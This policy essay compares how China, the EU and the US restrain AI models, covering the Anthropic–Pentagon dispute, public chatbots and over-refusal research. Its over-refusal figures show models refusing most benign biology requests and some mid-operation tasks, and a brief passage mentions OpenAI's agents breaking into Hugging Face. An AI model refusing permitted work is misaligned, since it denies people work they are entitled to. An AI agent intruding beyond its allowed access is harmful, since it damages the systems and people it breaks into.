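The law treats published weights more leniently for the same practical reason. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out the irony that the government restricted access to a hosted American model, though the weights of such models typically never leave the country, but has so far not placed export restrictions on open weights that anyone abroad can download.

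The Biden administration wrote an export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the control exempted any model whose weights had been published without restrictions on passing them on, and concludes that its exemptions left it largely symbolic. That is fair for open models, but the control could still have restricted the transfer of a closed model's weights to a foreign company. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The Harvard essay describes the rule as rescinded and Tech Policy Press describes the control as unenforced, but either way it currently restrains nobody.

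Export controls can therefore do most before a model's weights are published. When only one company holds the weights, giving a foreign national direct access to them is probably a release of technology. A government could in principle also forbid the company to publish them. In the United States, such a ban would face the objection that publishing weights is a form of speech. The existing exceptions for widely available software and informational materials reflect the same concern for free access to information.

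Khawam argues that once a model has been published, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are one such chokepoint for the largest models. The full version of GLM-5.3, for example, is too big for ordinary computers, so many people use it through a host. A government could require hosts in its territory to filter requests or check their customers. Attackers with enough hardware or a host abroad would avoid these controls, but casual users would find that harder.

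American controls also do not reach the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights eleven days later (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall he doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The Chinese government could stop future releases by its companies, and has reportedly discussed doing so, but neither it nor the American government can recall Kimi K3.

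### Speech, dangerous ability and disclosure

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Providers of services to the public in China | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Leading developers of closed American models, by agreement; a company that receives an export directive, by law |
| Main restraints | Political speech, pornography, discrimination, inaccurate content | Documentation for most models; reduction of severe risks for the most advanced | Hacking ability |
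| How anyone checks | Question sets with fixed pass rates, then filing with the regulator | Documents, the developer's own evaluations and Commission enforcement | A classified test that the NSA oversees |
| Open weights | Covered when someone offers them as a public service | Lighter duties below the systemic-risk threshold, full duties above it | Reportedly exempt from testing |

China has the most demanding rules on speech. They cover political answers as well as other content, and on politics they require the provider to favour the state's position, which is close to the opposite of even-handedness. A Chinese model's readiness to refuse political questions therefore does not show that it will refuse to help with an attack.

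For most developers, European law mainly requires disclosure. It restrains dangerous abilities only in the most advanced models, including those with open weights. For those models, it covers more dangers than the American tests do. American testing looks for one dangerous ability, and outsiders can't see the test. The strongest measure the US government has taken so far works only on hosted models.

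In all three systems, conduct rules have the least support. Chinese providers must work on accuracy, and the European Code calls for developers of the most advanced models to consider loss of human control. No comparable duty covers a model like Apertus. Its developers could leave out refusal training and still meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, as long as they had a copyright policy and published a summary of the training data.

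## When the government buys or runs the AI itself

Governments influence AI restraints as customers as well as lawmakers. A public buyer can write the behaviour it wants into a contract and choose another supplier if the first refuses. It may also want fewer restraints than commercial services have. Since 2025 the US government has asked suppliers to show that their models are politically neutral, and its Defense Department has demanded that one supplier drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

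### What the US neutrality order asks suppliers to show

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model has to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A supplier can therefore meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results that show where its model takes a position.

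The order covers even-handedness and honesty, but not weapons or sexual content. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism in that description. A model that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias might therefore meet the honesty requirement but still be suspected of breaching the requirement to be even-handed.

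The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the neutrality principle without the reference to diversity, and tells agencies to request four things from every supplier of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
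- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, known risks and test results;
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

For some uses, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency may also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the supplier's own bias tests. It can ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would cover training a model to pass China's political tests.

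Unlike the Chinese tests, the American guidance has no pass mark. Each agency decides whether the documents are good enough, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. But an agency can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a problem, and the order makes the supplier pay for removing the model.

The requirements do not apply to national security systems or to models that an agency downloads under a free open-source licence, though Vought tells agencies to check such downloads before using them. He also expects agencies that build their own models to document the training and testing. The Department of Energy (2026) has since written the guidance into its contracting instructions. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

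### Contract terms on lawful use

Other contract terms limit what a supplier can forbid. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the supplier's acceptable use policy can't prohibit anything the law allows.

In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, proposed its own clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would take precedence over the seller's commercial terms, according to *AI for Government* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. A company's usage limits could then no longer apply wherever they conflicted with the clause.

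After industry objected, GSA published a revised version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a cap on what a supplier pays when an agency removes its model. The revision was still a proposal in late July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

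### A government model that refuses less

Some companies already sell governments versions of their models with lighter safeguards. The best-documented example is Claude Gov, which the Defense Department has used since March 2025. When Anthropic announced it that June, it said the models "refuse less" when working with classified information. Anthropic gave no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference is.

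The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the other differences.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt, but cannot block anything |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can look for misuse | Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the risk scores |
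| Usage policy, January 2026 | Full list of restrictions | Allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, shows why a government might want such a version. In 2025 the commercial model refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model suitable for its work. Such an agency routinely asks about dangerous diseases, and a supplier that knows its customer can relax the safeguards for that customer alone.

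### Why Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out

The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

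On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an analyst may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and compile a profile of each person, and a law written with analysts in mind might not forbid that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

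The department's main argument was that the law and elected leaders, not a company, should set the limits on military action. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Officials later claimed that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" in operations. They based this on a December meeting at which, by their account, Anthropic said the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to either ban. They also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the department took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

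The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude's trained refusals are a separate restraint and could still block a task that the contract allowed. Even if the department had won the right to "all lawful uses", it would not have had a model that did everything it asked.

### The government's measures

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The government then acted within days:

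1. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Some, including the Defense Department, had six months to phase it out.
2. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.
3. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.
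4. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Negotiations continued nonetheless. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the department's risk assessment on 2 March, and two days later he told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to an agreement.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two supply chain laws. The federal district court in California suspended the measures challenged there in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The first supply chain law concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the court found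 that Anthropic was not one. The law also did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company.

The technical evidence supported Anthropic. Officials had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but the copy on the department's systems is fixed and Anthropic cannot access it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version. But the department and its cloud providers test every new version before use, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

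The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, which concerned a different law on supply chain security, passed in 2018. On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. It also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports regulating AI.

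The laws differ, but the judges also read similar evidence differently. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's reasons in the Washington case came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the same four pages that the California court found insufficient. The California judgment is more convincing on remote interference, because the government abandoned that claim. The Washington majority has a better point about refusals, since a model that declines a task in the middle of an operation is a real problem for an army. But refusals are a reason to buy a different model, which the California court agreed the department was free to do, and much weaker evidence that the supplier is dangerous.

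Anthropic has asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

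Until then, it seems that civilian agencies may use Claude and that defence contractors may use it except in their work for the Pentagon. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, described this position in April. The break was incomplete even within the Pentagon, since its National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model that month, according to press reports cited in the California judgment.

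### How the way of buying changes who is in control

A supplier's terms restrain a government only as long as the government needs that supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others to choose from. With an open-weight model, the department could run it on its own computers and train away any refusals it disliked. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ways a government can obtain a model, and the government's control over the restraints grows with each successive way.

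| How the government gets the model | What it can change | What it still depends on others for |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for access over the internet | Its own system prompt and any extra filters | Training, the supplier's filters and monitoring, and continued access |
| Licenses a private copy | Also the monitoring and, if the contract allows, the filters | Training, usage terms and new versions |
| Fine-tunes an existing model | Also the refusals and values | What the model learned in its first stage of training |
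| Trains a model from scratch | Every layer | Chips, and perhaps outside computing power |

Lu and colleagues include people who worked on public models in Singapore and Switzerland, so they have some stake in the case for building such models. They point out that governments often keep the details of AI contracts confidential, which can make it hard for citizens to learn which limits their government has asked a company to remove. The limits on Claude became public only because the two sides argued in the press.

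### Whether a public chatbot may decline a political topic

A government that runs a chatbot for its citizens faces different legal questions. In the United States, the answers depend on whose speech the chatbot produces.

Under the government speech doctrine, the First Amendment does not require the state to be neutral when it speaks for itself. A health department can urge people to get vaccinated without giving opponents equal space. But when the state regulates private speech, or opens a place or a fund for it, it can't discriminate by viewpoint. It can often limit which subjects are discussed, but it can't favour one opinion on a permitted subject.

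The Supreme Court explained how to tell government speech from private speech in *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022). Boston had let private groups raise flags of their choice outside its city hall but refused to let one group raise a Christian flag. The Court considered the history of that kind of expression, whom the public would take to be speaking, and how far the government had controlled the message. Boston had hardly controlled the flags' messages, so the Court held that they were private speech and the refusal was unlawful.

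For an official assistant that explains benefits or taxes, all three point mostly towards government speech. Governments have long answered such questions through leaflets and helplines, users would assume the agency was answering, and the agency chooses the model, the system prompt and the filters. The agency has less control than it has over a leaflet, because no official approves each answer, but much more than Boston had over the flags.

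A general assistant in a public library is a harder case. If a patron asks it to draft a letter to a newspaper, the letter will carry the patron's name and express the patron's opinion. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a public university that paid printing costs for student publications could not exclude one because of its religious viewpoint. A library that pays for help with writing looks similar. But in 2003 the Court upheld a law that made internet filters a condition of federal funding for libraries, and its leading opinion gave librarians wide discretion over what they offer.

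No American court seems to have decided a case about a public chatbot, so the outcomes in this table are predictions.

| What the chatbot does | If its answers are government speech | If it is a forum for users' speech |
|---|---|---|
| Declines all questions about immigration policy | Lawful | Probably lawful, if the limit suits the purpose of the service |
| Drafts the case for more immigration but refuses to draft the case for less | Lawful under the First Amendment | Unlawful |
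| Closes the accounts of users who criticise the government | No defence, because this punishes the user's speech | Unlawful |

A chatbot that declines a topic for everyone is therefore fairly safe under either doctrine. The government speech doctrine gives the least protection when a chatbot answers but takes a side. Courts usually reason that voters can remove a government whose message they dislike. That works for a poster, which everyone can see, but each chatbot user sees only their own conversation, so a consistent slant could go unnoticed for a long time.

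### Neutrality duties in Europe

European law often restrains the state most when the state speaks in its own name. In 2020 Chancellor Angela Merkel criticised the election of a German state premier with votes from the far-right party AfD, and the government published her remarks on official websites. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2022 that this had violated the party's right to compete on equal terms. In the United States, similar remarks would have been permitted as government speech. German ministries may still explain and defend their policies, so a ministry's chatbot could probably argue for a new pension law but not against an opposition party.

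Even the design of a public tool can breach the duty of equal treatment. Germany's federal agency for civic education runs Wahl-O-Mat, a website that compares users' opinions with party programmes. In May 2019 a court in Cologne stopped the agency from offering it because users could compare their views with only eight parties at a time, which disadvantaged small parties. The site returned a few days later after a settlement. A public chatbot that answered questions about an election by describing only "the main parties" might attract the same complaint.

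These duties vary between countries, and the German cases concern competition between parties more than policy debates. The European Convention on Human Rights protects people's freedom to receive information without interference from public authorities, and forbids discrimination by political opinion in how that right is secured. It probably doesn't require a tax assistant to discuss immigration. As in the United States, refusing to discuss immigration with anyone is legally much safer than answering for only one side.

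### Keeping ministers away from the answers

A minister could steer a public chatbot by rewriting its system prompt, choosing the documents it searches, or ordering new training. Several designs make this harder.

One is an independent body modelled on a public broadcaster, with its own board, a legal duty of impartiality and funding fixed for several years. No country appears to have tried this for AI. Broadcasters' experience suggests that governments can still put pressure on such bodies through appointments and funding. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that politicians had too much influence on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national broadcaster, and limited them to a third of the seats. In July 2025 the US Congress took back about $1.1 billion meant for public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed it began to close down.

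Switzerland left the development of its public model, Apertus, to universities. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that Apertus is deliberately kept largely independent of Swiss political institutions because its scientists want to keep control of decisions about the project. This keeps ministers away from the training, but Sanders and Schneier, who support public AI, note that citizens also have less oversight of Apertus than they might expect over a public water or electricity company. The universities rely on public grants of computing time, which a hostile government could decline to renew. They also don't control what an operator does later, so a ministry that runs Apertus can write any system prompt it likes.

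Universities and public laboratories can also depend on companies. Singapore's public model, SEA-LION, was first trained from scratch, but recent versions mostly adapt open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. Its developers can't see those companies' training data, so the model may inherit a slant that Singapore's government didn't choose.

Publishing the rules is cheaper. The developers of Apertus have published the Swiss AI Charter, the principles they used in its training, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts for claude.ai. Publication makes a crude instruction, such as one to praise the government, embarrassing to write. But it doesn't prove that the service is using the published prompt, and it can't reveal a bias that came from the training data. If a public service used open weights, outsiders could check it better by running the same weights with the published prompt and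 comparing the answers with those of the live service. Small differences would be normal, because a model's output is partly random, but a consistent difference on one political subject would justify investigating.

Outside auditors can test for bias directly, as CAISI did with the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. An audit of a ministry's own chatbot would need an auditor whom the ministry could not appoint or dismiss. It would also have to report results for each topic, because an average can hide a slant on one of them. If the auditor tested 150 topics and the ministry had slanted only the answers about a corruption scandal, the chatbot would still be balanced on 99.3% of topics. Even a good audit would find the slant only after people had read the answers, and a minister could change the prompt again the next day, so the auditor would have to return without warning.

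## Whether a public or open AI should keep the commercial restraints

Boards, auditors and published prompts can limit a minister's influence over a public chatbot, but they don't settle which restraints it should have. Some people want developers of open models to match the safeguards of commercial services or keep the weights private. Others want models without imposed limits, so that each user can decide what limits to apply. Supporters of public AI would keep restraints but let the public choose them. A developer could also build only a narrow core of restraints into the model and leave the rest to each operator.

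### Matching commercial safeguards or keeping the weights private

Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its closed-model business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also welcomes proposals to exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities, an exemption that would presumably cover Apertus.

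In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would allow developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. For the most advanced systems, they suggest giving the weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

The case for this position is strongest in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time would favour the attackers, and the developer could not take the model back.

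Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, objects that if the United States gave up on open weights, less safe Chinese models would fill the gap. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

Such a model could help businesses and public bodies that want a safe model they can run themselves. It would do less to stop attackers, who would still choose the least restrained model available. Hedlin hopes American researchers will develop safeguards that people can't easily strip out, but nobody has managed this yet. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. Until China cooperates, American tests would delay dangerous open models only as long as Chinese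 developers take to catch up.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, gave the best-known defence of models without built-in limits in 2023. Eric Hartford makes and publishes such models. At the time, developers often trained open models on answers from ChatGPT, and the models picked up its refusals along with its knowledge. OpenAI's decisions about what a chatbot should decline therefore spread to models that OpenAI had not made. Hartford gives four reasons for removing these refusals:

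- American popular culture is only one culture, and every country, religion and political group should be able to have its own model.
- Refusals get in the way of lawful uses, such as novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and simple curiosity about dangerous subjects.
- People own their computers, so a model running on one should do what its owner asks, as a car or a knife does.
- Anyone who wants to add their own values needs a model without someone else's values to start from.

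Hartford makes an exception for popular services that anyone can easily reach on the web, calling it "unarguably a good thing" for these to resist dangerous questions. A public chatbot is such a service, so even Hartford's argument gives a ministry no reason to remove the chatbot's misuse safeguards.

The comparison with a knife works for erotica, which affects only the people who choose to read it, but is much less convincing for a model that can break into other people's browsers. Hartford answers that users are responsible for what they do with a model. The law treats most tools this way, but the approach depends on the police finding the offender and on the damage being limited. Punishing someone for causing an epidemic would do little to help its victims. Hartford was also writing about models with at most 30 billion weights, long before GLM-5.3.

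Removing a model's limits doesn't make it neutral either. Hartford tried to remove biased answers as well as refusals from the training data. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could identify biased answers without adding their own bias. Hartford doesn't answer this in the essay, but he could reply that users are free to choose another model.

Later defenders of open weights make a more limited claim. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published in July, argues that closed models leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers and that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and asks for protections against demonstrated harms, so it doesn't defend unrestricted models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration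 of power the clearest argument for open models.

The signatories have interests of their own. Chip makers and hosting companies earn more when more people run models. Google and OpenAI also signed, but Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that they still depend on the closed-model business that Anthropic was left to defend alone.

### Letting the public choose the restraints

Sanders and Schneier blame many of AI's harms on the business strategies of the companies that build it. They propose public AI, which governments or public institutions would develop for the public good and offer at cost, like a utility. They first argued for it with the political scientist Henry Farrell in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing for Apertus cost between $36 million and $100 million, which a small rich country can afford.

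Their proposal doesn't imply looser restraints. A public AI could adopt a company's rules word for word and still satisfy the proposal if citizens had a real say in the decision. Apertus does not fully meet that standard, because its scientists want to keep control of decisions about the project.

*Collective Constitutional AI* is the most detailed test of whether ordinary people can write such rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation:

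1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had some familiarity with generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, beginning with 21 that the researchers supplied. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes in all.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and suggestions that training could not carry out, which left 275 statements.
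4. A program sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
5. The researchers turned the highest-scoring statements into a charter of 75 principles. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own charter, and kept everything else the same.

The score for a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus and each P is the estimated share of that group that agrees. Suppose 70% of participants are in group A, and that 90% of group A and 50% of group B support a statement. Overall support is 78%, but the score is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The lowest score that earned a place in the charter was about 0.72, so every principle needed the support of at least 72% of each group.

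*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective charter is a kind of majority rule. The score partly answers this objection, because it protects a minority that is large enough for the program to identify as a group. But a religious community of 2% would probably be absorbed into one of the two groups, where its votes would hardly affect the result.

The two charters shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did equally well in general knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They judged the model trained on Anthropic's charter slightly more harmless, by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess. With that gap, raters would choose it as the more harmless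 model in about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant.

The model trained on the public's rules was more permissive than the other model in one case and stricter in another. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model refused to write a very scary story about death, which the other model wrote. One of the public's principles was to choose the "least scary" response. Participants may have had threats in mind, but the training applied the principle to fiction as well.

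Voting on principles one at a time also left conflicts between them unresolved. The charter includes both a principle favouring answers "without filter" and one forbidding advice on breaking the law. The selection method left out the most divisive questions. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so neither side's statement entered the charter. In this experiment, the researchers left the model to settle how to answer when those values conflict. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants discuss the issues and see examples of answers, which might help.

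OpenAI has also consulted the public but kept the final decision. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive questions. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers by OpenAI's charter, the Model Spec. That model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have raised the figure. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes and set others aside. A company can learn a lot this way, but Sanders and Schneier want the public to have authority over the result.

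### A narrow core with local additions

The remaining option is to train a few restraints into the model and leave the others to whoever runs it. OpenAI's charter has a similar structure, which the company calls a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, businesses using the model can add instructions within those limits, and users can adjust what is left. OpenAI has released an edition of the charter into the public domain, so a public project could keep the structure and write its own rules.

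This would answer much of Hartford's complaint about American values, because a Swiss ministry and a Catholic school could each adapt the same model. Hartford calls a similar idea "composable alignment" but wants to start from a model with no restraints. That isn't strictly necessary, since operators already change the behaviour of models that have them.

However, additions can weaken the core, because even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Operators could reduce this risk by changing only the system prompt where that is enough. The developer could also keep the most dangerous biology out of the training data, so that safety depends less on refusals.

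Whoever writes the core would have considerable power, even if it is short. Even a rule that sounds uncontroversial, such as "Do not help with weapons", requires someone to decide whether it covers a vaccine researcher's question about a virus. Publishing the core with worked examples and letting the public comment on both would help.

### Whether company restraints serve the public or the company

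Critics often say, with some truth, that companies restrain their models to avoid lawsuits and bad headlines. An older version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people. Hartford also describes alignment as legal and public relations protection for the publisher.

A restraint can be useful even if a company adopts it for selfish reasons. A company that fears a lawsuit over a poisoning has good reason to stop its model from giving dangerous medical advice. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar point out in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that training models not to repeat offensive stereotypes made it possible to sell chatbots. Users wanted chatbots to avoid those stereotypes as much as the companies did.

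The two interests diverge when a refusal does the harm. A company can face a scandal over a bad answer but rarely gets into trouble for refusing to answer, so it has an incentive to refuse too much, especially on embarrassing subjects. American women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some states. Their concern isn't evidence that this happens, but someone who needs the information can lose a great deal if it does.

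Restraints that look political can also reduce trust. A commenter on the forum post *Public facing censorship is safety theater* argues that many centrists and conservatives see technology companies' restraints as left-wing censorship, and come to distrust AI safety research too. The commenter offers no survey evidence, but the risk is a good reason to keep rules about insults separate from rules about weapons.

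Public operators also have reputations to protect. A minister may fear an embarrassing screenshot more than a company does, and governments often limit official chatbots to a few subjects. Moving a model to a public operator therefore doesn't remove the incentive to refuse too much. It may even strengthen that incentive, because citizens usually can't switch to another tax office the way dissatisfied customers can switch companies.

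### How often models refuse harmless requests

The evidence on over-refusal varies greatly by subject. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o's rate reached 2% in Zulu, so an average can hide a problem for speakers of one language. The test counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, so it would have missed evasive answers.

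*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that recent models refuse no more than 2.8% of the harmless requests in three older tests. They refuse between 15% and 45% on FalseReject, a newer test whose harmless requests are written to look suspicious. Because those requests are deliberately difficult, the FalseReject rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user is refused.

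The same study separates trained refusals from blocks by outside filters. On one hard set of harmless requests, a filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about 74% of the failures, and removing the trained refusals would fix only the rest. Anyone who downloaded such a model would not get the filter, and a public operator could set its own filter's threshold.

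Biology is where commercial caution costs honest users most. The figures below come from *RefusalBench* (2026), which sent biological research requests to several models.

| Model | Refused, all requests | Refused, benign requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | Not broken down |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | Not broken down |
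| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | Not broken down |

The benign results come from only 12 requests, each repeated five times, and Anthropic has since loosened its biology filters for Fable 5. Even so, a model that refuses nine in ten benign requests is nearly useless to a biologist. Low refusal rates on the full set aren't necessarily better, because it also included requests that weren't benign, and a careful model might have refused some of those. Refusals also depended heavily on framing, and presenting the requests differently raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

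Refusals can also delay defenders in an emergency. Hugging Face reportedly turned to GLM-5.2 during the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. This explanation is second-hand, from *開放權重之爭* (knightmare, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology forum.

A better-written answer can reduce some of these drawbacks. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to answers that gave part of what they had asked for. A public health chatbot that won't discuss how to grow a virus could still explain how it spreads and whom to contact about laboratory work.

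### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that the public wants some restraints but doesn't value them all equally. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 to rate how important several features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Feature | United States | Germany |
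|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People who strongly supported free speech gave safety measures slightly higher ratings than others did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not think of a chatbot's output as speech in the same sense as a person's.

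The survey can't settle whether everyone should have to use a restrained model, because respondents said only what they wanted from their own. It also combined bomb instructions and other "harmful" content in one question and didn't mention that restraints lead to refused requests. OpenAI's study helps a little, because its participants disagreed with the company's charter most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. People therefore seem to broadly support safeguards against misuse but disagree about content rules.

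### Whether removable restraints burden only honest users

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. Narayanan and colleagues partly agree with the argument that refusals therefore inconvenience honest people without stopping criminals. They call trained restraints pointless against anyone who can write code or has a small budget, and would rather strengthen the targets that such people attack.

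But few users are determined attackers. Narayanan and colleagues write that "regular people use products, not technologies". Most people never change the model that comes with an app, so its defaults govern most use. Those defaults can stop a teenager from producing dozens of bullying messages on impulse, and can keep the model from insulting someone who only wanted help with an essay.

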